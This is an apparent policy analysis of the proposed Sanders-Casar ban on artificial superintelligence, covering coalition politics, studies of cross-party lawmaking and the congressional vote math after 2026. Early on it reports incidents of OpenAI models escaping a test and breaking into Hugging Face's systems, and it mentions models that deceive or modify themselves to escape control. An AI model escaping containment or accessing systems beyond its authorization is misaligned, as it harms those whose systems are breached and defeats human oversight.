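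The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls. Sanders had called on Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, who was visiting Washington the week Sanders introduced the bill.

### Arguments over the bill

Sanders and Casar based their case on events that summer. Sanders's office pointed to OpenAI models that had escaped a test and broken into the computer systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and to similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Sanders argues that if the companies admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build stronger AI. In a statement published by Sanders's office, Casar said cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck."

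Some employees of AI companies agreed. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

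The same incidents support the objection that the bill is too broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors do say in their September 23 release that current models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate AI research. Any chatbot that can write a convincing scam email also has, in some sense, the capacity to deceive people.

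Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about AI's use in medicine. He is right that it would not pause all AI, because most AI programs fall far below the threshold. But the objection is sound for the leading models, and the sponsors can hardly call that effect unintended, since they want companies to remove those abilities. They could answer the objection better by banning specific, measurable abilities, such as giving a novice working instructions for a biological weapon, instead of a general capacity for deception.

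Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the bill as announced because its ban was permanent and unilateral. He accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years.

The ban's permanence departs from the 2025 statement, whose signers had agreed to a ban with conditions for lifting it. Neither Bannon nor Beck had endorsed a permanent ban or a pause on systems below superintelligence. Supporters could say that "permanent" means the ban has no expiry date, and that a later Congress could repeal it if scientists solved the problem. But repeal would have to pass both chambers, probably with 60 votes in the Senate, so the ban could stay in force after the reasons for it no longer applied.

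The objection to acting alone is harder to answer. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies did not, the United States could lose its lead without making anyone safer from superintelligence. Supporters can reply that the United States has time to negotiate if it is as far ahead as Trump says. But the bill would start the pause before any agreement, and China would have less to gain by signing one.

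Other opponents object to losing the benefits of more advanced AI. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" in a statement from ITIF (2026). He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower families' costs. A ban limited to superintelligence would leave many of those gains available, but the pause would delay some of them, though it is unclear how many.

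### The sponsors come from one side

The Standard names Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, as an original House sponsor alongside Casar. Sanders is an independent who votes with the Democrats. The First Step Act and most of the other left-right measures had lead sponsors from both parties, but press coverage of this bill names no Republican sponsor.

The bill also lacks support from some people who share its aims, including Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign strategist who could have vouched for it to Republicans. Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously," but he wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

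Its sponsors seem to be trying to make it a Democratic priority instead. Casar and Sanders said in September that the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if they won Congress, which they did in November. Ansari has called for putting a pause and a ban at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1." That could win the bill floor time, but the more Democrats present it as their own, the harder it becomes for conservatives to support it, and Democrats don't have the 60 senators needed to overcome a filibuster on their own.

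In early December, both bills were still in committee. The sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January and could recruit Republicans before then.

### Sanders, Bannon and Hawley want different things

Josh Hawley of Missouri has gone further than almost any other Republican senator in trying to restrain AI companies.

| | Sanders | Bannon | Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Congress | The president | Congress and the courts |
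| What should happen to AI companies | A pause, then federal approval, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Tougher restrictions, with no detailed plan | Safety testing, and lawsuits over harm |
| What to do about China | Negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI | Cut off chips and technology, and expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories | Cut technology ties |

Bannon told the assembly, "This is not legislation; this has to be executive action." A president can act in a day, without the votes of 60 senators. He can tighten export controls or restrict visas under existing law, but he can't create a cabinet department or a new crime, and his successor can cancel his orders. Bannon's plan also depends on Trump, who called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax the day before the assembly. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

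Sanders and Bannon disagree most about China. Sanders wants a treaty with the Chinese government. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to domestic rules.

The United States can negotiate a treaty with China while restricting exports to it. It signed nuclear arms treaties with the Soviet Union in the 1970s while restricting the technology that Western companies could sell there. Sanders's bill already lists export controls as a way to stop superintelligence abroad, so a single bill could deny China advanced chips and direct the State Department to negotiate. However, a treaty would need inspections, and China would be less likely to admit inspectors while the United States was expelling Chinese citizens.

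The demand to remove Chinese nationals from laboratories would probably split the supporters of any joint bill, because progressives would see it as discrimination by nationality. Removing them would also slow American AI, since many of the leading researchers at American companies and universities come from China. Some supporters of a pause might welcome that, but some of those researchers would continue the work in China, where American rules would not apply.

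The disagreement over China doesn't follow party lines neatly. Steinhauser, on the right, called in September for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. Ro Khanna, the California Democrat who worked with Thomas Massie on the Epstein files, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards." A clause calling for diplomacy might therefore win over some Republicans, though perhaps not those who follow Bannon.

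Hawley's preference for lawsuits is easier to combine with the others. If a company's chatbot encourages a child to hurt himself, a jury can make the company pay, and other companies will take more care. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and if superintelligence did what its critics fear, there might be no court left to hear the case, so liability alone can't replace a ban. The same law could include both, provided that federal approval of a model did not protect its developer from lawsuits. Otherwise Hawley might see the new department as a gift to the industry.

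Senators from both parties have sponsored a bill to test advanced AI, but the bill that would stop development has sponsors from only one side. Hawley's S. 2938, which Blumenthal and Blackburn cosponsor, would forbid companies to deploy advanced AI without complying with a federal evaluation program, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to PolicyRisk. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* adds that the program would examine systems that might match human thinking in most fields or modify themselves to escape control. Companies could go on building such systems while the government tested them.

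### What the public says about a ban

The Future of Life Institute released a poll with its 2025 statement. In the survey of 2,000 American adults, which the institute had commissioned, 64 percent thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 percent favored fast development without regulation.

The 64 percent figure combines two groups who want different laws. Those who would allow superhuman AI once it is proven safe support something like the statement, while those who would never allow it support something closer to the bill. The first group's answer is also easy to give, since few people would say they want a powerful technology before anyone knows it is safe.

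In an earlier poll for the AI Policy Institute, in September 2023, YouGov asked more bluntly whether regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. Sixty-three percent said yes, about one in five weren't sure, and the rest disagreed. The two polls' results are close, which suggests that the majority did not depend on one choice of words. But organizations that want restrictions paid for both polls, and neither measured how many people would still say yes if American companies had to stop while Chinese companies continued.

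Independent polling shows negative opinions of AI more clearly than demand for a particular law. In an NBC survey from early 2026, reported by Understanding AI, 26 percent of Americans had a positive impression of AI and 46 percent a negative one. People who dislike AI because of fake pictures or electricity bills may not want to imprison engineers for building superintelligence.

The campaign can use the majorities to reassure nervous members of Congress that voters are unlikely to punish them for supporting a ban. The majorities are much weaker evidence that voters would punish members for opposing one, as many Republicans feared would happen if they opposed releasing the Epstein files.

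### Friction among the activists

Organizers of protests against superintelligence have had trouble with allies on the left. On February 28, 2026, Pause AI, which wants to halt the training of the most advanced AI systems, held a protest in Britain with a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI could wipe out humanity, attended and disliked most of the speeches. He described the mood as "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he did not want to support, and he felt that Pull the Plug was not cooperating on what the two groups had in common.

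It was one man's reaction to one protest, but it points to a practical problem. A speech against billionaires pleases the left but may drive away conservatives and the AI company engineers the campaign hopes to win over. Without such speeches, the crowd might be much smaller. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, can draw only so many protesters who share his main worry.

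On March 21, Michaël Trazzi led a march in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race, where protesters asked AI companies to pause if all their competitors did too. About 200 people came, compared with about 25 at earlier American protests of this kind. Trazzi told Understanding AI that he had deliberately chosen a demand that company leaders and employees could support. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had already said "I think so" when a journalist asked whether he would back a pause that every company joined. That was four months after Trazzi and another protester went on hunger strike outside DeepMind's office the previous autumn.

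The march avoided arguments by leaving out the details of the pause, such as who would check that companies had stopped. The campaign against Pentagon spending had also left details open, but it could rely on cuts already in law. Supporters of an AI pause would have to settle the details themselves.

Labor unions bring members and money, but they too have different aims. Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and work, said the head of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, would have no clear answer if asked what AI policy they wanted. Unions have made more progress through contracts. After the Hollywood strikes of 2023, actors won control over digital copies of themselves, and studios agreed not to replace writers with AI. A union that can win such terms from an employer has less reason to use its influence in Congress to push for a ban.

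Elections create more direct conflicts. In a North Carolina primary, AI safety donors opposed Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed, and she narrowly lost to the incumbent, Valerie Foushee. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener ran for Nancy Pelosi's House seat against opponents including Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Wiener wrote SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and is among the politicians most closely associated with AI safety.

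Many issues besides AI decided these contests, and allies on one bill often support different candidates. But a member who takes a political risk for the ban will want to know that the rest of the coalition would help at the next election. Sanders has asked AI executives to stop funding political groups that attack candidates who favor strict rules. Those candidates would also be safer if the ban's supporters did not fund campaigns against one another.

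### Whether the alliance is only symbolic

Sanders and Bannon shared a stage for an afternoon at the September assembly, then went back to making incompatible demands of different branches of government. NPR said that the two showed little sign of agreement on how to regulate AI, and Curi wrote that the event had shown the limits of the new alliance.

The organizers presented the mix of speakers as evidence that both parties were genuinely alarmed, but they did not claim to have a common bill. On the event's web page, they described their purpose as keeping "a space grounded in trust and collaborative problem-solving." That is a fair defense of an early meeting, since the prison reform alliance also spent years persuading each side that the other's interest was sincere before it had a federal bill to promote.

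Prison reformers, however, could cite Texas and a growing number of Republican officials who had already voted for reform, while supporters of a ban on superintelligence have no state example. The two Republican lawmakers whom Scripps News lists among the assembly's speakers will both have left Congress by mid-January. Blackburn will be governor of Tennessee, and Roy gave up his House seat to run for attorney general of Texas.

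## What studies of many bills say about cross-party support

The First Step Act and the first Epstein files law are famous partly because they passed. Suppose members from the two wings sponsored 200 bills together over a decade, and four became law. If journalists covered only those four and two of the failures, readers would conclude that such bills usually pass, although 98 percent failed. Dagan and Teles wrote *Prison Break* about an unusual success, and even the climate campaign among New America's four cases was large enough to attract substantial funding.

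Selection can also hide a coalition's achievements. When a Speaker quietly drops a bill because both wings would vote against it, no vote is recorded and the wings get no credit.

Political scientists have tried to avoid these problems by analyzing hundreds or thousands of bills and votes. But hardly any of them set out to study left-right coalitions, so most of their evidence is indirect.

### How often a majority party gets its way

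Curry and Lee (2019), in *Non-Party Government*, listed what majority parties in Congress wanted to achieve between 1985 and 2016. They took these priorities from party leaders' opening speeches and from bills given the low numbers reserved for leaders. They used news coverage to judge whether the party got most of what it wanted, some of it or nothing. Curry and Lee (2022), in *One Obstacle among Many*, extended the list to 2020, bringing the total to 284 priorities.

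| What the majority party got | When one party held the House, Senate and presidency | When control was divided |
|---|---|---|
| Most of what it wanted | 35% | 15% |
| Some of what it wanted | 22% | 34% |
| Nothing | 43% | 51% |

Having one party adopt a cause therefore helps less than campaigners might hope. Even with full control of Congress and the White House, parties failed completely on 43 percent of their priorities. The filibuster explains only a third of those failures; in the rest, the party's own members could not agree. Democrats held 256 House seats in 2009 but needed Republican votes to pass a climate bill there. Senate leaders never held a cloture vote on one.

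Getting at least something on about half of these priorities is still a high success rate, since only a few of every hundred bills introduced in Congress become law. Leaders may choose priorities that already have a good chance, which would make them look a little more effective than they are. But a left-right bill that no leader wants starts with the much lower success rate of bills in general.

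A longer historical record also suggests that party control matters. In *Divided Government and Significant Legislation*, Ansolabehere, Palmer and Schneer (2018) counted significant acts of Congress from 1789 to 2010. In the twentieth century, Congress passed about four more per two-year term when one party controlled the government. But party control did not explain the broad changes in output over time. Richard Nixon got far more significant laws from a Democratic Congress in 1969 than William McKinley got from a Republican one in 1897.

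When majority parties succeed, they usually have support from the other party. Of the priorities on which they got at least some of what they wanted by 2016, 79 percent passed with the support of most of the other party in at least one chamber, and 86 percent were endorsed by at least one of the other party's top leaders. Only 10 of the 254 priorities to that date were cases in which a party got most of what it wanted with most of the other party opposed in both chambers and none of the other party's top leaders in support.

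### Landmark laws

Curry and Lee also examined recorded votes on laws that Congress passed between 1973 and 2016, including the landmark laws listed by the political scientist David Mayhew. On average, 66 percent of the House minority party voted for a landmark law. The majority party did not have enough votes to pass about 40 percent of these laws on its own in the House and a third in the Senate. Cross-party support for new laws was nearly as high in recent Congresses as in the 1970s, even though the parties had moved much further apart.

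Mayhew began the list for *Divided We Govern* (1991), relying on what journalists and policy experts judged important. The First Step Act passed too late for this analysis, but the publisher's summary of *The Limits of Party* calls "the recent criminal justice reform legislation" a landmark. Being on such a list would not make the First Step Act or the USA Freedom Act a major law by the stricter test of reach, cost and durability, because observers cannot know in the year a law passes whether it will last.

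A more serious limit is that these votes come only from bills that became law, so we can't use them to tell whether cross-party support helps a bill succeed. The Kids Online Safety Act won 91 Senate votes but died in the House, so a study of enacted laws would leave it out. Curry and Lee also note that the minority party may vote for a bill once it looks certain to pass, to share the credit. Most House Republicans did much the same on the first Epstein bill in 2025, though they were in the majority.

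### Cosponsors from the other party

A better test would include bills that failed. In *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022) used all public bills introduced in Congress from 1973 to 2016. For each member in each two-year Congress, they calculated the average share of cosponsors (members who formally add their names to a colleague's bill) who came from the other party.

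Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, sponsored two House bills that drew cosponsors in 2013 and 2014. Democrats were two of the five cosponsors on one bill and two of the three on the other, so his average share of Democratic cosponsors is (0.40 + 0.67) / 2, or about 0.53.

The researchers compared this share with each member's effectiveness score, which rises as more of the member's bills advance toward becoming law. The average score is 1.0. They controlled for factors including seniority, ideology and committee posts. They also compared each member's results across different Congresses, so that a few naturally gifted legislators would not produce the result.

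When the share of cosponsors from the other party rose by about 19 percentage points, the score rose by 0.08 in the House and 0.06 in the Senate. The relationship was about as strong in recent, polarized Congresses as in earlier ones. It also held when the researchers counted only significant laws that had attracted media attention.

This is encouraging for anyone recruiting allies from the other party, but in the same analysis, holding power helped much more. In the House, belonging to the majority party was associated with a gain of 0.79, and chairing a committee with a gain of 2.77. The gain for chairs was more than 30 times the gain from the extra cosponsors. Winning over one committee chair would probably help a bill more than winning over a large number of ordinary members.

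Support from the other party can't replace support from a member's own party either. Members were most effective when about half of their cosponsors came from each party, and less effective when most came from the other party. A Republican whose only cosponsors are Democrats is past that point.

The study does not prove that cosponsors cause bills to advance. Members may cosponsor a bill from the other party because it is mild, or because they expect it to pass. Committee chairs attract more cosponsors from the other party than ordinary members, perhaps because people want a chair's goodwill. Comparing each member's record across Congresses controls for lasting differences in talent, but not for changes in the bills they sponsor. If a senator sponsors a cautious bill in one Congress and a radical one in the next, the radical bill may attract fewer cosponsors and get less far, even if the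 cosponsors made no difference.

The effectiveness score also leaves out obstruction and amendments. For example, Marsha Blackburn's amendment that struck the freeze on state AI laws would have added nothing to her score. The score therefore misses the kind of success that left-right coalitions seem to have most often.

Other studies have found broadly similar results. *Minority Party Capacity in Congress* cites a 2020 study by Ryan in which minority-party support for a bill in committee predicted its later success. *The Bipartisan Path Revisited* (Dobson 2025) examines 401,720 bills from 43 state legislatures between 2009 and 2018. State evidence is especially relevant to left-right coalitions because the prison reformers won in Texas and Georgia before they won in Congress.

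### Unusual allies among lobbyists

Interest groups also choose between familiar partners and unlikely ones. *Strange Bedfellows* (Phinney 2017) studies lobbying on American social policy, where advocates for poor people rarely have much money or many votes. Phinney argued that such groups can gain influence by working with very different organizations. If a business association and an antipoverty group both support a proposal, a legislator learns that it has broader appeal than either group could show alone.

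Lorenz (2020), in *Prioritized Interests*, tested a version of this idea on bills in Congress. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues cite his work as evidence that diverse groups of lobbyists help bills move through committee. Lorenz argues that a chair with limited time looks for bills that can survive the later stages, and that support from several kinds of interests is a useful sign that a bill can. A long list of similar organizations is less informative, because they would probably all have supported the bill anyway.

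*When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) found that diverse lobbying coalitions in several European countries did better on issues that attracted a lot of public attention. On issues that attracted less, the effort of holding unlike partners together could outweigh the benefit of diversity. European legislatures differ from Congress in many ways, but the dispute over criminal intent that troubled the 2015 sentencing bill is an example of the difficulty Junk describes.

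These studies have the same problem with cause and effect as the research on cosponsors. Lobbyists choose which bills to work on, and a bill that both a bank and a labor union can support may require little of either. Committee attention is also only an early stage in passing a law. The Kids Online Safety Act, which also had varied supporters, cleared committee repeatedly without becoming law.

### Why the two ends vote against the middle

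*Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery 2023) comes closest to studying the wings themselves, though its aim was to solve a measurement problem. Standard methods infer members' ideology from their votes, on the assumption that members who vote together want similar things. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez often votes against her party's bills because they are not liberal enough, while Republicans oppose the same bills because they are too liberal. One widely used measure therefore placed her among the most conservative House Democrats.

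A hypothetical chamber of 100 members shows how this happens. Policies range from 0 on the left to 100 on the right. Current law is at 60, and the center-left proposes a bill at 45.

| Group | Members | Preferred policy | Distance from bill | Distance from current law | Vote if members choose whichever is closer | Vote if the bill must also be within 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 12 | 0 | 45 | 60 | Yes | No |
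| Center-left | 40 | 30 | 15 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Center-right | 33 | 70 | 25 | 10 | No | No |
| Far right | 15 | 100 | 55 | 40 | No | No |

If members choose whichever option is closer to what they want, the far left votes yes and the bill passes 52 to 48. But if they reject any bill more than 40 points from what they want, the far left joins the right in voting no, and the bill fails 40 to 60. Current law then stays at 60 on the scale, further from the far left's goal than the bill it rejected.

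The 60 members who defeated the bill can't agree on a replacement, because the far left will accept nothing to the right of 40 on the left-right scale, and the center-right would replace current law only with a bill between 60 and 80.

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery built a model in which members closest to a bill's position are the most likely to vote for it, and the chance of a yes vote falls for members further to the left or right. They fitted it to 846 House votes from 2019 and 2020. The model placed Ocasio-Cortez and her closest allies on the far left, where their public statements suggest they belong. It also placed Ro Khanna well to the left of where a standard model had put him. Among Republicans, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy stood out as conservatives who regularly opposed their party's bills for not being conservative enough.

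They estimate that nearly 17 percent of House votes in that Congress followed the ends-against-the-middle pattern. Across both chambers from 2007 to 2020, the share ranged from about one in ten to one in three. So the ends vote together fairly often, but that doesn't mean they often win. In early 2019 some liberal Democrats opposed a bill to avert a government shutdown because it did too little to cut immigrant detention, while Republicans objected over money for a border wall. Later that year liberals opposed a spending package because they thought it gave the military too much, while Republicans opposed it because they thought it gave the military too little. The House passed both bills anyway.

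There is still no agreement on why members reject a bill that would improve matters by their own standards. Some may want to show voters that they are loyal to their principles, and others may be holding out for a better offer. Holding out sometimes works, as it did for the civil rights groups that opposed the House prison bill in May 2018 and got a stronger law in December. But Andy Biggs voted against the Republican health care bill in 2017 because it fell short of full repeal, and no repeal passed.

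### When both wings want the same thing

A single left-right scale does not fit every left-right coalition. On surveillance, the two wings distrusted the government for different reasons but wanted a similar change. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery know of no version of their model that handles more than one scale, but the invented chamber can still illustrate the difference.

The scale can also measure how much phone data the government may collect, with current law at 90. The far left and far right both prefer 10, while the center left and center right both prefer 70. The far left and far right can agree on a bill at 10, but together they have only 27 votes. The other 24 votes they need for a majority would have to come from the center, whose members would rather keep current law, which is 20 points from their position, than accept a bill 60 points away.

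Those members would accept a bill at 55, because it is only 15 points from their preferred policy. Such a bill could pass with votes from the center alone. The wings would have moved policy a long way from 90, but most of the remaining distance to 10 would be off the agenda. A member who insisted on a bill within 40 points of 10 would vote no. Justin Amash did something similar in 2015, when he voted against the USA Freedom Act after helping to start the campaign that led to it.

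So even when both wings want the same policy, they usually have to move their bill toward the center to pass it. How far they have to move it depends on what happens if the bill fails. If the surveillance power is about to expire, the centers compare the bill with 0 instead of 90. They would accept a bill as low as 10, because 10 is 60 points from the policy they prefer and 0 is 70 points from it. In practice, the centers can also try to renew the power unchanged, as Mitch McConnell did in 2015.

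### Support from the mainstream and support from the wings

Most of the larger studies cannot distinguish a left-right coalition from an ordinary bipartisan one. Suppose a Democrat introduces two bills, each with ten Democratic and ten Republican cosponsors. The Republicans on the first bill are moderates from competitive districts, while those on the second belong to the party's right wing. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues would give both bills a share of 0.5. But the moderates may bring votes from the center, while the right-wing cosponsors may bring only votes from their own wing, unless their support makes it politically safer for other Republicans to vote for the bill.

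Curry and Lee measure mainstream support more directly, by checking for the support of a majority of the other party or the endorsement of its leaders. Support from a few dozen members of the outer wing would not meet either test. Their results are therefore strong evidence that laws commonly have support from the other party's mainstream, but they provide little evidence about what the wings can do alone.

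Harbridge-Yong and colleagues found that moderates attract more cosponsors from the other party than extreme members do, but that cosponsoring the other party's bills matters more than being moderate. House members who made a quarter of their cosponsorships on the other party's bills could expect the share of cross-party cosponsors on their own bills to be about 16 percentage points higher than members who never did this. Some very ideological members who returned favors in this way attracted more support from the other party than centrists who did not.

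An earlier working paper, Volden and Wiseman's *Are Bipartisan Lawmakers More Effective?* (2016), found that bipartisan support was at least as important for ideological extremists as for centrists. That would help explain how Bernie Sanders or Mike Lee can benefit from allies outside his party. But the working paper also found that the benefit was greater in recent Congresses and for the minority party, while the 2022 article found no clear change over time and roughly equal proportional benefits for both parties, so it is safer to treat the result for extremists as provisional. It also doesn't show whether their allies came from the opposite wing or from the center.

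The evidence suggests that a major law has the best chance of passing when the mainstream of both parties supports it, or when one party is large and united enough to pass it alone. Curry and Lee found ten clear partisan victories, nine of which came when one party held the House, the Senate and the presidency. The ten include the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation. Both laws imposed large costs on organized interests.

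None of these studies shows the two wings passing a major law without either kind of support. The studies also don't rule out that the wings can help at the start, because they mostly record who supported a bill, not who supported it first. Congress publishes the date each cosponsor joins, so researchers could check whether bills that begin with the two wings later gain centrist support more often than similar bills that begin with one party.

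## The votes an AI pause law would need after the 2026 elections

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 3, 2027, and some of them want the party to adopt an AI pause as its own cause. If it did, a pause bill could get the hearings and floor time that left-right coalitions usually have to fight for. But Donald Trump will be president until January 2029 and can veto it.

### Seats and thresholds

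Democrats will have at least 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173 (CBS News, *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*). Louisiana will fill the last two seats on December 12 (WWNO, *Dec. 12 election predictions; end of Hurricane season*, 2026), in two runoffs that are each between a Republican and a Democrat (Gallinaro, *Democrat Pat Moore to face Republican Gabe Firment in District 5 runoff*, 2026). In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats to 44, counting independents such as Bernie Sanders who vote with them.

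At full attendance, a bill needs 218 votes in the House, so Democrats could pass a pause there without any Republicans even if 42 Democrats voted no. Cloture in the Senate takes 60 votes, so a pause would need four Republicans if every Democrat voted yes. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. A united Democratic Party would then need 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, about a sixth of the party's House members and a quarter of its senators. If Democrats won both Louisiana runoffs, they would need 28 House Republicans for an override.

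A Democratic Senate majority could end the cloture requirement without Republican votes. A simple majority can change how the Senate applies its rules, as Democrats did for most nominations in 2013 and Republicans did for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. But the veto is in the Constitution, so even if the Democratic Party backed a pause, it would need Republican votes to override Trump unless he let the bill become law. Only seven Republican senators voted for the Yemen resolution in 2019, which concerned a foreign war that few voters followed.

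These numbers assume that every Democrat votes for a pause. The table shows how many Republican votes a pause would need if some Democrats voted no, assuming Democrats have 260 House seats.

| Democrats who vote no | Republicans needed to pass the House | To end debate in the Senate | To override a veto in the House | To override a veto in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 30 | 11 |
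| One in ten (26 representatives, 6 senators) | 0 | 10 | 56 | 17 |
| One in five (52 representatives, 11 senators) | 10 | 15 | 82 | 22 |

If one Democrat in five voted no, overriding a veto would require the votes of half the Republicans in the Senate and nearly half of those in the House.

### Democrats disagree about a pause

Neither chamber has voted on a halt to AI training, so members' statements are the best guide to how they would vote. Some Democrats want one. Crowell & Moring report that Ro Khanna, who cosponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, also plans to introduce a bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. William Lawrence, who won a Michigan House seat by campaigning against local data centers, has called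 for a pause on AI development.

Other Democrats who work on AI want rules that would let companies keep training models. Mark Warner of Virginia, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposes a federal process for testing models. Maria Cantwell of Washington wants strong federal standards, independent testing and prompt reports of safety incidents. Scott Wiener, who won Nancy Pelosi's old House seat, proposes verified safety standards with fines for violations. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who has written the House Democrats' most developed AI bill, said in July that it would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive."

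The Democratic Party's older leaders are trying to repair its relations with the technology industry. In September, Barack Obama, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi endorsed Project Blueprint, which shares that aim and promotes what Harris called "sensible" oversight. Hindustan Times reports that its main funder, the investor Ron Conway, has also supported Leading the Future, a political fund that helped weaken state AI laws.

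A vote on energy permits is another reason to doubt that Democrats would be united. On December 1, 46 House Democrats, more than one in five, helped pass a bill that would speed up approvals for data centers and other projects on federal land, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026). Some may have voted for it because it would also help renewable energy, and a member could support both faster permits and a halt to training the largest models. But they voted for the bill over the objections of environmental groups and Native American tribes, which suggests that many Democrats will resist pressure from the left when jobs and energy prices are involved.

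### What the party leaders say

Trump has been hostile to every proposal for an AI slowdown. In September he called the idea that AI endangers humanity a "hoax" and described people who want to slow it down as "treasonists," according to Hindustan Times. He said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A week later he told the United Nations, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," Common Dreams reported.

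Mike Johnson, the outgoing Speaker, says AI companies can police themselves and should slow down if they want to. He will lose control of the House schedule in January, but a veto override could succeed only if members who share his view changed their minds.

John Thune, who will probably stay on as the Senate's top Republican, is more open to regulation. He has been negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published it by mid-September, but it was thought that the bill would let the government ask a court to stop the release of a dangerous model, according to Hindustan Times. Thune told reporters that he considered the bill the "right approach" but wasn't sure it would advance, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His deputy, John Barrasso, did not see a solution that would get a vote.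 As minority leader, Thune could block a pause if he kept 41 of his 44 senators together.

Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, and Chuck Schumer, who will be Senate majority leader, both called for urgent action on AI in September. Neither committed to a pause, and Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing. In October he declined to rule out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own powers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On December 1 Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he wants one.

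A pause would also have to compete with other Democratic priorities. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) describes a 100-day agenda focused on the cost of living and investigations of the administration, with quick votes to reverse Medicaid cuts and restore health insurance tax credits. AI is a priority too, and an exit poll found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills or chatbots rather than superintelligence.

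### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

Johnson told reporters in September that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the United States would "lose our edge to China." Republicans also use this argument against much milder measures. At a Senate hearing where Josh Hawley proposed making AI companies liable for harm, Joni Ernst of Iowa warned about falling behind China and Rick Scott of Florida insisted that the country stay competitive, according to MeriTalk.

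The objection is strongest against a long pause that only American companies must obey. Suppose they are nine months ahead of their Chinese competitors. If the Chinese companies continue at the same pace, a six-month pause would shrink the lead to three months, and a one-year pause would put the Chinese companies ahead. The Sanders-Casar pause would last until a new department was ready, which could easily take more than a year.

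Supporters of a pause reply that being the first to build something nobody can control is no advantage. That is a good answer if superintelligence is likely to escape control, because it would endanger Americans no matter who built it. The argument will not persuade people who, like Trump, think the danger is invented.

A reply more likely to appeal to Republicans is that Washington can slow China down too. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and American companies such as Nvidia design the best ones. Lau and colleagues report that Johnson and Jeffries both support adding chip export limits to the annual defense bill. One bill under discussion, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely.

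The administration's record on chip exports makes its warnings about China less convincing. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips, which are powerful enough for advanced AI, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China, though none had shipped. But the objection still applies, because Chinese companies could keep training on the chips they already have, and on Chinese-made ones, while American companies paused.

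Congress could instead write a pause bill that takes effect only when China accepts a matching halt. That would largely meet Johnson's objection if inspectors could verify that China had stopped. However, the president would have to negotiate the agreement and decide whether China was complying, so a president who opposed a pause could prevent it from starting.

### Persuading Trump

Steve Bannon wants the president to restrain AI companies through executive action. Sanders trusts Trump less but also thinks he might be open to persuasion on AI safety. "He changes his mind every day," Sanders told NPR, as quoted in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026).

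Trump's support would matter more than that of any group of legislators. If he agreed to sign a pause, a united Democratic Party would need no House Republicans and only four Republican senators instead of 11. Those four would also be easier to find, since many Republicans dropped their objections to the First Step Act and the first Epstein bill once Trump supported those bills.

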